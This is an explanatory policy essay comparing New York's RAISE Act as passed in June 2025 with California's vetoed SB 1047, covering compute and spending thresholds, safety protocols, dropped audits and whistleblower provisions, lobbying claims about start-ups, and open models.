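# Did New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, repeat the flaws of California's SB 1047?

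## What were SB 1047's supposed flaws?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025 as S6953-B/A6453-B. Critics linked it to SB 1047, a California bill on the same subject that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024.

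The day before the vote, Will Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, wrote that the New York bill, like SB 1047, singled out models above a certain size and cost. In *New York needs balance in AI*, Marc Alessi, a former assemblyman who runs an association of business incubators, called SB 1047 the basis for the RAISE Act and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, replied that the New York bill drew on lessons from SB 1047 and dealt with industry's main complaints. Who is right depends partly on what was wrong with SB 1047, and accounts of that in 2024 differed widely.

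### What SB 1047 would have done

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train a model by running a program that works through enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take nearly twelve days to reach the threshold.

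Legislators care whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but nobody can test that until the model exists. They use compute as a stand-in for danger because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. The match is loose, since better methods get the same ability out of less compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) therefore required a state agency to reset its compute threshold by 2027 and every year after that, so that it would catch models posing a significant risk.

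Under SB 1047, a model also had to have used more than $100 million worth of computing to count as a "covered model", the bill's term for a frontier model. A fine-tuned version of a covered model (one trained further on new data) counted too if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and publish a redacted safety and security protocol, which was its plan for testing the model and managing its risks. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not use or release the model. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or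 $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Cloud companies had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model.

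The state attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits, which could seek money or a court order but not prison time. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the threshold.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers backed the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

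### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost rather than their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law confined to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he thought the framework was too rigid for such a fast-changing technology and drew on too little evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

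Newsom was open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted. He did not mention liability for misuse, the shutdown rule, open models, start-ups or the size of the fines. He did worry about innovation, but his main complaint about the bill's scope was that it covered too few models. Alessi's summary, that such a broad proposal threatened to halt innovation, is therefore exaggerated.

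Some of Newsom's objections fit the bill's text better than others. The charge of rigidity is the weakest, because the agency would update the compute threshold every year, although it could not change the $100 million floor or the duties themselves. The charge about size and cost is fair as a description. The March 2024 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar floor and also covered any model likely to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. By August, legislators had removed the benchmark clause and added the floor. Those changes exempted cheaper models but left the bill more open to Newsom's later objection about size and cost.

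Supporters did not accept that these were flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, answered the veto message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi. He argued that people can use a general model for almost any purpose and that nobody can enforce rules on its use once its weights are public, so a law meant to prevent catastrophe has to bind the developer before release. He also did not believe that Newsom would have signed a bill covering more models, because weeks earlier the governor had warned of a "chilling effect". He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said much the same and added that a high threshold keeps barriers low for start-ups.

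The part about Newsom's motives is guesswork. Piper's point about start-ups is stronger, because it means that two of the standard complaints conflict. The more small models a law covers, the more small firms it burdens. Her point does not answer Newsom's worry that a small model could be just as dangerous as a large one, which is an empirical question.

### What the other opponents objected to

Industry groups, academics and members of Congress had been making a mostly different case since the summer. Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August, partly on the advice of the AI developer Anthropic (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Some of their letters predate those amendments, so some of the best-known objections are to wording that was changed before the bill reached Newsom.

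**Liability for other people's misuse** comes up in nearly all the letters. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition on 6 September, gave the example of a stranger fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the developer had never used. It said holding the developer responsible would be like making an engine builder guarantee every car anyone might put the engine in. NetChoice (2024), a trade association writing with seven other groups, thought the bill's basic mistake was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

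The amendments had addressed part of this complaint. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that under the amended bill a developer was not responsible if a criminal could have done the damage just as easily without its model. The chamber's claim that developers would be "automatically liable" was already wrong when the chamber made it. But part of the complaint still held, because the duty of care extended to "derivatives", including some copies that other people had altered. A developer who published a model's weights would have had to think about what strangers might do with them.

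Critics also objected to the bill's **vague standards**. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out in a letter of 7 August that the tests and benchmarks developers would need to comply barely existed (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and listed four factors for courts to weigh, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers. The chamber still asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if some possibility of critical harm remained. A developer could, because the bill forbade only unreasonable risks. The chamber also said that critical harm included automated phishing, but this is true only of phishing that kills on a mass scale or does $500 million in damage.

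NetChoice's narrower objection was that the cost threshold depended on average market prices for cloud computing, even though big customers negotiate their own prices. The enrolled text (the final version sent to the governor) reduced this problem by letting the developer make a reasonable estimate.

Opponents could have cited better examples of SB 1047's flaws. The bill did not define how many deaths count as "mass casualties". Read literally, its clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the most common kind of altered copy, one fine-tuned for less, fell outside the definition of a derivative.

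The **full shutdown** requirement, or "kill switch", alarmed people who work with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared for students and university researchers, in remarks that CalChamber (2024) reprinted. The March version of the bill required a kill switch with no stated limit. The enrolled text limits full shutdown to the training of covered models and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so developers need not be able to shut down copies running on other people's machines. A developer could still cut off a start-up that rents access to a model on the developer's own servers, but it could do so without any law.

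The remaining fear was that legal risk would stop companies from releasing open models. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) gave the amendments some credit but argued that the bill would still push developers toward closed models, and that models released openly in other states would reach Californians over the internet anyway.

**Burdens on start-ups** concerned the National Venture Capital Association, which argued in its letter of 6 August (NVCA, 2024) that compliance work falls hardest on small teams and would drive them out of California. If this refers to direct duties, it is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, and Calvin noted that the August amendments also prevented any agency from changing the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The argument is stronger for indirect effects, because small firms build on models that large firms give away and suffer if the large firms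 stop. Lofgren and Eshoo added that rules for a handful of giant companies encourage those companies to shape the rules.

**A new regulator** was part of the bill from the start. The March version would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certificates, issue standards and advise the attorney general. The August amendments removed the division and gave its three main tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. They kept a Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules and enlarged it from five members to nine. NetChoice still objected to the agency's power to change the definition of a covered model. Newsom mentioned the board without criticizing it.

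Early versions also allowed **penalties before any harm**. The NVCA complained that developers could be fined for failing to certify a model's safety and imprisoned for misrepresenting its capabilities. Its letter quotes a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a phrase from the March version that is not in the enrolled text. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and limited fines on developers to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers could therefore still be fined for an imminent threat before any harm occurred, and the attorney general could still ask a court for an order against any violation.

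Two other objections had less to do with the bill's drafting. NetChoice called the harms entirely theoretical, and Lofgren found little scientific evidence for them. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do such things and that the question was whether AI would make it easier. This dispute overlaps with Newsom's remarks about evidence. OpenAI wanted a federal framework instead of state law. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticized a single provision. A preference for federal rules counts against any state bill, however well written, so it cannot show that New York repeated California's mistakes.

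### The alleged flaws

The first four come from Newsom's veto message, though other opponents shared some of them. The other six come from the letters.

1. The bill chose its targets by size and cost instead of actual risk, and so offered a false sense of security about smaller models.
2. It ignored where and for what purpose people use a system.
3. It could not adapt as the technology changed.
4. It rested on too little evidence.
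5. It made developers liable for what other people do with their models.
6. Its standards were too vague to follow.
7. Its full shutdown rule and its legal risks would have discouraged open models.
8. It burdened start-ups, directly or by cutting off the models they build on.
9. It created a new regulatory body.
10. It allowed penalties before any harm had occurred.

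## What did the New York bill keep from SB 1047, and what did it drop?

One of the ten objections to SB 1047, about a new regulatory body, never applied to New York's bill. Half of the objection about open models never applied either, because no version of the bill required a full shutdown. The bill originally included several other parts of SB 1047, such as outside audits and whistleblower protection, but these were removed three days before the vote. People on both sides kept describing the longer version after that.

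### From draft to passage

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade before he ran for office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview that predates the last amendments, he recalled that drafts had been circulating since about July or August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He sent a draft to five or six major AI labs and asked for their red lines, then sent out a revised version around December.

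In January 2025 a journalist at MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft of the bill. The article, which Government Technology also ran as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, reported that Bores had left out SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, public computing cluster and kill switch. The draft still included audits and whistleblower protection.

New York bills usually have matching versions in the two chambers, and each amendment produces a new print with a letter after the bill's number. The Assembly version went to its first committee on 5 March and reached its A print on 16 May, according to Open States' record of the bill, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March, and its A print followed on 3 June. Both chambers moved to a B print on 9 June. On 12 June the Assembly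 substituted the Senate version for its own, and both chambers passed it that day.

The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Assembly Republicans split 24 to 22 in favor and cast all of that chamber's no votes, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the passed text. The only no vote in the Senate came from a Democrat. The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States.

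### The duties in the passed text

Nearly all the duties are in section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). They apply to "large developers", companies that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer must implement a written safety and security protocol with five elements:

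1. It describes reasonable protections and procedures that would reduce the risk of critical harm.
2. It describes cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the developer's frontier models, including by "sophisticated actors", a phrase Bores said covers foreign states.
3. It sets out in detail how the developer will test whether the model poses an unreasonable risk. The tests must consider whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model, and whether it could escape its developer's or user's control.
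4. It enables "the large developer or third party" to comply with the law.
5. It names senior staff who are responsible for compliance.

The fourth element is odd because the law puts no duties on third parties. Earlier versions of the bill required the protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The phrase looks like a remnant of that requirement, from when the bill still provided for auditors.

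The RAISE Act requires a company's protocol to include a testing procedure, but leaves open which tests to run and how good they have to be. Mowshowitz joked that a company could write a protocol saying it ran no tests, and face only embarrassment or perhaps a lawsuit, but a company that did so would already have broken the law.

The developer must publish the protocol and send the published version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The developer may redact passages where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally confidential information. Either office can ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law requires. The developer must keep the unredacted version, with a record of every revision, for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

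The developer must also keep its test results for just as long, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. SB 1047 had almost the same requirement, but it would have been more useful there because a yearly auditor would have had a right to see unredacted material. The June 2025 bill gives no outsider a right to the test records. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to get them.

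A developer must also put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment, and may not deploy the model if an unreasonable risk remains. Every year it must review the protocol to account for its models' new capabilities and industry best practices, and publish any material changes. It must report safety incidents within 72 hours. It may not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the law requires.

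All of this depends on what "deploy" means. Under the bill, a company deploys a model when it uses the model itself or gives a third party access to it, except to train or develop that model, to evaluate it or other models, or to comply with the law. thezvi's gloss mentions only third-party access, but Bores confirmed on the podcast that most internal use would count. The host, Nathan Labenz, had asked because AI companies may eventually keep their strongest models in-house and use them for their own research. On a plain reading, the bill covers that case, since the exception doesn't extend to using a model to build its successor. SB 1047 covered internal use too.

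The two bills differ more on timing, because SB 1047's duties began before training. Under the June 2025 bill, a company training its first frontier model would have no duties until it was ready to use or release the model, even though someone could steal it before then. The difference would be smaller for an established developer, because its existing protocol has to describe security for all the frontier models it controls.

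### Kept, dropped and cut

The comparison below uses the enrolled text of SB 1047 and the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. "Never included" means that no version of the New York bill contained the provision.

| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | June 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety and security protocol | Before training | Kept, but before deployment |
| Test records that others can replicate | Yes | Kept |
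| Deployment ban | Yes | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Kept |
| Full shutdown | Yes | Never included |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | Never included |
| CalCompute (public computing cluster) | Planned, if funded | Never included |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | Never included |
| Compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Every year | Never included |
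| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | In the March print; cut on 9 June |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | In the March print; cut on 9 June |
| Duties before training | For every covered model | For new developers only in the March print; cut on 9 June |
| Clause on corporate structure | Yes | In the March print; cut on 9 June |
| Fines as a share of compute cost | 10 and 30 percent | 5 and 15 percent in the March print; fixed sums by 3 June |
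| Exemption for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | In the March print; gone by 3 June |

The New York State Senate's A print of 3 June still had the audits, the whistleblower section, the duty before training and the clause on corporate structure, but the B print of 9 June had none of them. The percentage fines were removed earlier, along with a duty to report total compute cost to the attorney general, a figure the state would have needed to calculate those fines.

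Some of these provisions had been narrower in New York than in California from the start. In the New York State Senate's March print, the duty before training applied only to a company that was not yet a large developer but would become one if its training run went as planned. Such a company had to write and publish a protocol, but could leave out the parts on testing. By 3 June it no longer had to publish the protocol, only to send a copy to the homeland security division.

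The New York bill copied SB 1047's clause on corporate structure almost word for word. If a company had arranged its affiliates to escape liability, a court could hold them jointly liable. Without this clause, a company could try to place a model in a subsidiary with little money, and the attorney general would have to rely on ordinary company law, which lets courts hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary only in narrow circumstances. A neighboring clause voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability to its customers.

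Some of the deletions removed protections for developers. SB 1047 did not apply where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The March version of New York's bill also had this exemption, but the version passed in June 2025 does not. SB 1047 also exempted protocols held by the attorney general from public records requests, while the passed New York bill relies on the general exceptions in the state's public records law.

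### How well Bores described his changes

Shortly before introducing the bill, Bores called it "simplified and streamlined" but aimed at the same problem as SB 1047. He said he had removed the most controversial provisions, exempted universities and added protection for smaller companies, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*.

Most of this is accurate. The RAISE Act dropped the kill switch and the regulator, the two parts of SB 1047's structure that critics had fought hardest. It added an exemption for academic research. It was also much simpler, partly because it regulated fewer kinds of business. It left out SB 1047's requirements that cloud companies check their customers and be able to shut down a customer's computing.

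But some of what Bores left out had little to do with the 2024 criticism. He dropped CalCompute, which was meant to give researchers and smaller firms access to computing power, though none of the ten objections concerned it. Another change was mostly in wording. The January 2025 draft dropped SB 1047's term "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-funded attacker, but the passed bill still calls for developers to defend their models against sophisticated actors.

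On the podcast, Bores went further and said he had probably accepted 95 percent of the public critiques of the previous year's legislation. That figure is too high if he meant changes to the text. Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, and New York's bill still did so. Large parts of the New York bill also clearly come from SB 1047, including the categories of safety incident, the 72-hour deadline and the rules on keeping records, so Alessi was right to call the California bill its basis.

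The bigger difficulty is that the B print later removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections, two of the four requirements Bores had used to sum up the bill. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations*, an interview from the spring, he listed the four as having a safety plan, having a third party audit it, disclosing critical safety incidents, and not firing employees who raise fears. On the podcast he described audits as "really core" and whistleblower protections as "extremely core".

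Neither was among the main objections to SB 1047, so their removal is hard to count as a lesson from California. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, attributes the removal of the audits to worries about their cost and effectiveness.

MultiState quotes Bores as saying the whistleblower section was dropped because the New York Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct. On the podcast, however, he said the section added protection for people reporting a catastrophic risk that might not be illegal. His explanation is still mostly sound, because Section 740 of the Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The dropped section did expressly cover unpaid advisers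 who work on critical risks. Its penalty was only $10,000 per employee, which Bores thought too small to worry companies of this size.

### Whether the cuts went too far

Some supporters regretted the cuts. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post called the loss of the whistleblower section a shame and thought New York's version was arguably better written than a federal proposal of the time. Mowshowitz himself strongly supported the passed bill but considered it "insufficient on its own".

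The audits are probably the greater loss. Bores had conceded on the podcast that the bill largely let companies evaluate themselves. He named two checks on this, the annual audit and the legal standard of reasonableness, and only the legal standard survived. The attorney general could still read a company's protocol, but to find out whether the company followed it, the state would have to investigate or wait for an incident report or for an insider to come forward.

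But New York had already made its audits weaker than California's by leaving out the regulator. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write binding rules for auditors, and courts could have fined auditors who broke them. The March print required AI auditors only to follow "best practices", at a time when the field had few settled ones. Labenz pointed out that the groups that test AI models depend on the developers for access and are careful not to offend them, and Bores agreed that this was a real risk. He compared the audits to SOC 2, the security review that technology companies commonly demand of their suppliers, but SOC 2 auditors work in an established field.

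A weak audit might still have been better than none. Days after the vote, the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto published its final report, which recommended third-party assessment of frontier models. New York had just removed the part of its bill closest to that recommendation.

### Arguments about a bill that no longer existed

Rinehart's op-ed appeared on 11 June, two days after the B print. It lists three provisions that were no longer in the bill: regular third-party audits, whistleblower protection, and fines of 5 and 15 percent of compute costs. Fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages at least eight days before the op-ed appeared. Rinehart put the possible fines at $5 million to $15 million, half those amounts.

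Rinehart asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. That objection no longer applied once the bill dropped the audit requirement. His objection to long record-keeping still applied, as did his broader argument that AI models are the wrong place to look for safety.

His estimate of the work the bill would require is harder to judge. He had several leading language models read the act and predict the hours needed to comply. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. If he gave them the version his op-ed describes, the figures include work on audits that the passed bill did not require. In the Assembly debate, Bores argued that the burden was light by citing an opposition estimate, apparently this one, of one full-time employee.

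Opponents who relied on old text made the bill look more burdensome than it was, but supporters and news outlets made the same kind of mistake. The Assembly's press release of 13 June, the day after the vote, still said the bill provided for third-party review of safety plans, a safeguard that legislators had just removed. A report on 16 June by a public radio station, WRVO (2025), repeated the error. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) cited the bill that had passed as A.B. 6453A, the earlier print of 16 May.

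## Would it have burdened start-ups and open models, and did it regulate size instead of risk?

The June 2025 bill imposes duties only on "large developers", so whether it would have burdened start-ups depends mostly on which companies met that definition.

### Who counted as a large developer

Under the New York State Senate's text, a model can qualify as a frontier model by size or by distillation. It qualifies by size if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's outputs, so that it gains similar capabilities. The smaller model qualifies if the larger one meets the size test and the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. A model distilled from another distilled model does not count.

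A developer counts as large only if it has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that has trained a model of qualifying size has already spent that much, so the $100 million total matters only for companies whose frontier models are all distilled. Many descriptions of the bill are wrong on this point.

The bill counts only the cost of a model's final training run, at average published US cloud prices. Failed runs, experiments, salaries and the cost of serving customers do not count. Developers train models in stages, so a company might argue that "final" covers only the last stage. The more natural reading is that it covers the whole run that produced the model, but not the trial runs before it.

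Accredited universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research. If a developer transfers all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient becomes the large developer, apparently regardless of its own spending. A small company that bought a failed lab's model outright could therefore take on every duty in the bill without having trained anything. Downloading an open model would not make a company a large developer, since the original developer normally keeps its rights and only licenses the model.

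SB 1047 set the same threshold for large models. It had no rule on distillation, and its fine-tuning rule applied only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill would have reset its compute thresholds every year and raised its dollar figures with inflation. Changing any number in New York's bill would require a new law.

### Three companies under both bills

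A start-up that builds an app on another firm's model has no obligations under either bill, because it has not trained a frontier model. Adapting the model a little doesn't change that. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz mentioned a research project that drastically changed an OpenAI model's behavior by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, for about $25.

The next example is a firm that spends $6 million distilling a frontier model and trains nothing else. Under the RAISE Act, its product is a frontier model, but the firm is not a large developer because its spending is $94 million short of the $100 million total. It would have to make 17 such models to have any duties. SB 1047 would not have covered the firm either. Even if it had started from the weights of a covered model, so that its work counted as fine-tuning, $6 million is below California's $10 million threshold.

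The bills could differ in how they treat a firm that spends $15 million fine-tuning a frontier model. New York's bill has no rule on fine-tuning. A court might conceivably treat the altered model as a new frontier model, but the firm would still be far below the $100 million threshold. Under SB 1047, the firm meets the cost threshold but must also have used enough computing power. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $15 million buys 1.5 × 10^25, half of what the bill requires. Computing prices would have to halve before the firm became a developer with its own duties. Until then, its model would count as a derivative, and the original developer would have to take reasonable care over it.

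So New York's bill was no harder on small companies than California's in any of these cases, and in the last one it was potentially easier.

### The $5 million mistake

Several law firms gave their clients a different account of which companies the bill covered. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) left out the $100 million total and treated $5 million of distillation as enough to bring a company under the bill. It also warned that record-keeping might push smaller start-ups out of the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed both the total and the $5 million as criteria for a large developer, but didn't make clear whether a company had to meet both. A summary in the National Law Review described the two conditions correctly.

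The clearest error came after Hochul had signed the bill, when Eden (2026) wrote in *New York's RAISE Act* that a start-up with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would need the full set of protocols, reviews and incident reports. He called this a "knowledge distillation trap". But his own summary puts those duties on large developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a test from the deal Hochul had negotiated. His start-up would be exempt under that test and under the June 2025 one. Amendments removed the distillation rule a few months later, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

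Some supporters made the same mistake but used it to argue for the bill. Bores said on the podcast that the distillation rule was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model had drawn wide attention in early 2025. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the rule was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek under New York's rules. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that "they just let China off the hook" when Hochul proposed dropping it.

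The rule would have covered DeepSeek only if it had spent more than $100 million on qualifying models. Bores told Labenz that the $100 million "is its own threshold", and that DeepSeek's V3 would have been exempt anyway because the OpenAI model it had allegedly learned from was too small to be a frontier model. Labenz recalled a reported training cost of about $6 million for V3, so even with a qualifying teacher model, DeepSeek would have been in the same position as the distilling firm above. Eden also makes a fair point that New York's attorney general has little practical hold over a foreign developer with no presence in the United States.

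Some companies do distill their competitors' models. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. A firm doing this on a large enough budget would have met New York's definition. But the rule would probably have mattered most for the large developers' own products. As MultiState noted, they often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models. A company already over $100 million would have had to test such a version and publish a protocol for it, even though it was well below the size threshold.

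### The campaign on behalf of start-ups

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". thezvi quoted her and replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. Alessi wrote in his op-ed that the bill would impose new liabilities on start-ups and compliance costs on "deployers like small and medium-sized businesses". He said New York City has more than 2,000 AI start-ups.

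Alessi's claim about deployers is wrong, because the bill puts no duties on businesses that use someone else's model. January's claim is wrong for nearly all of her 9,000 companies for the same reason. Neither January nor Alessi named a company that had trained a frontier model.

*Protect New York's Tech Economy* is a web page from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It tried to address the $100 million threshold, arguing that spending accumulates over a company's whole life and includes all its research, "so every startup will eventually be covered". The page was right about accumulation, since the bill sets no time limit, but wrong about the rest. Research spending does not count, and neither does training any model that falls short of the frontier definition, so a start-up that never trains a frontier model stays at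 zero. The page also warned about $5 million distilled models without mentioning that the $100 million threshold still applied.

By October 2025 the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act alone had appeared more than six million times. Some of its warnings are hard to attribute to any one bill. American Innovators Network said in its petition *Stop the RAISE Act* that early-stage start-ups "could be forced to shut down", but the petition opposed three bills at once and cited an earlier version of the RAISE Act, the A print.

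The sponsors responded by pointing to the bill's spending threshold. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, said the law applied only to the largest AI companies, those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. In July, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, accused large technology companies and venture capitalists of funding a "disinformation campaign". Disinformation implies intent, which is hard to show, but the sponsors, not the campaign, were right about the threshold.

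The bill defines large companies by their spending on computing, so it could cover one with few staff and no revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which people in the field believe is doing large training runs without selling anything. Such a company is a start-up in the ordinary sense, but it can afford a compliance officer.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores also disputed the claim that companies would leave New York. He wrote that the state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and on anyone holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and that Wall Street did not move to Delaware. Banks have many other reasons to stay, so the comparison proves less than he suggests. The bill's scope clause is a better reply, because it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the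 state. A developer that moved its office to New Jersey would still be covered unless it also stopped offering its model to New Yorkers.

Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse, raised a similar worry about universities. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, he argued that the academic exemption might not protect partnerships with industry, and that models could be delayed while awaiting government approval. The bill does not require such approval. The exemption does not mention partnerships, but a university would need it only after spending $100 million on frontier training, and a company that works with a university has duties only if it is already a large developer.

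### How many developers the bill would have covered

On the podcast, Bores guessed that the number was "still single digits", perhaps just into double digits. That may have been too high for June 2025. thezvi, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, thought that only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10^26 operations. If so, xAI was the only clear case, and other leading labs would have come under the bill with their next generation of models. The distillation rule may not have applied to any model.

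New York never kept a register under these definitions, and companies seldom disclose their training compute, so any count of covered companies in late 2026 is an estimate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates. Amazon, a few Chinese labs and a company like Safe Superintelligence might also qualify, which would put the total between five and a dozen. thezvi reported an OpenAI model's forecast that about six American companies would be training frontier models by 2029 and another six would be distilling them for more than $5 million. The distillers would count only if they also passed the $100 million total.

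### Open models

The more serious argument about start-ups is that the bill would hurt them indirectly, by depriving them of the open models they build on. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers, made this case to legislative leaders two days before the vote. It called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It argued that developers of open models cannot anticipate and prevent misuse as the bill demands, because they do not control how others use their models. It predicted that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models, leaving those companies to pay for closed models or use outdated ones.

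The RAISE Act left out SB 1047's full shutdown rule, but it does not exempt open models. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the bill's definition includes making a model available for modification and copying. The safeguards, the testing for dangerous modifications and the deployment ban therefore all apply before release. Developers must also report a critical failure of controls that limit modification if it provides evidence of increased risk.

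Bores described the bill as "agnostic" about open and closed models. A developer could monitor use on its own platform, check its customers' identities, or publish the weights, so long as it thought about the risk. Although this wording is neutral, the same standard of risk is harder for an open model to meet. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block a user or add a safeguard after release, but once weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

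That still falls well short of a ban. The AI Alliance wrote of an "indefinite range of downstream uses", but the bill covers only harms on the scale of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two specified ways. A developer could release an open model that could not contribute much to such a harm, even after tampering, once it had published a protocol and kept test records. If tampering made the model that dangerous, the bill would block its release, and the AI Alliance is right that closed developers would then have an advantage. Whether this is a flaw depends on how likely one thinks such models are.

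In June 2025 the burden on start-ups would have been small. If Epoch's estimates were right, no open model then available was large enough for the bill to cover. Labenz expected Meta's planned Llama 4 Behemoth to be the first. The burden would have grown as open models got larger, and a start-up could have lost access to a model even if the bill didn't cover the start-up itself.

### Size as a stand-in for risk

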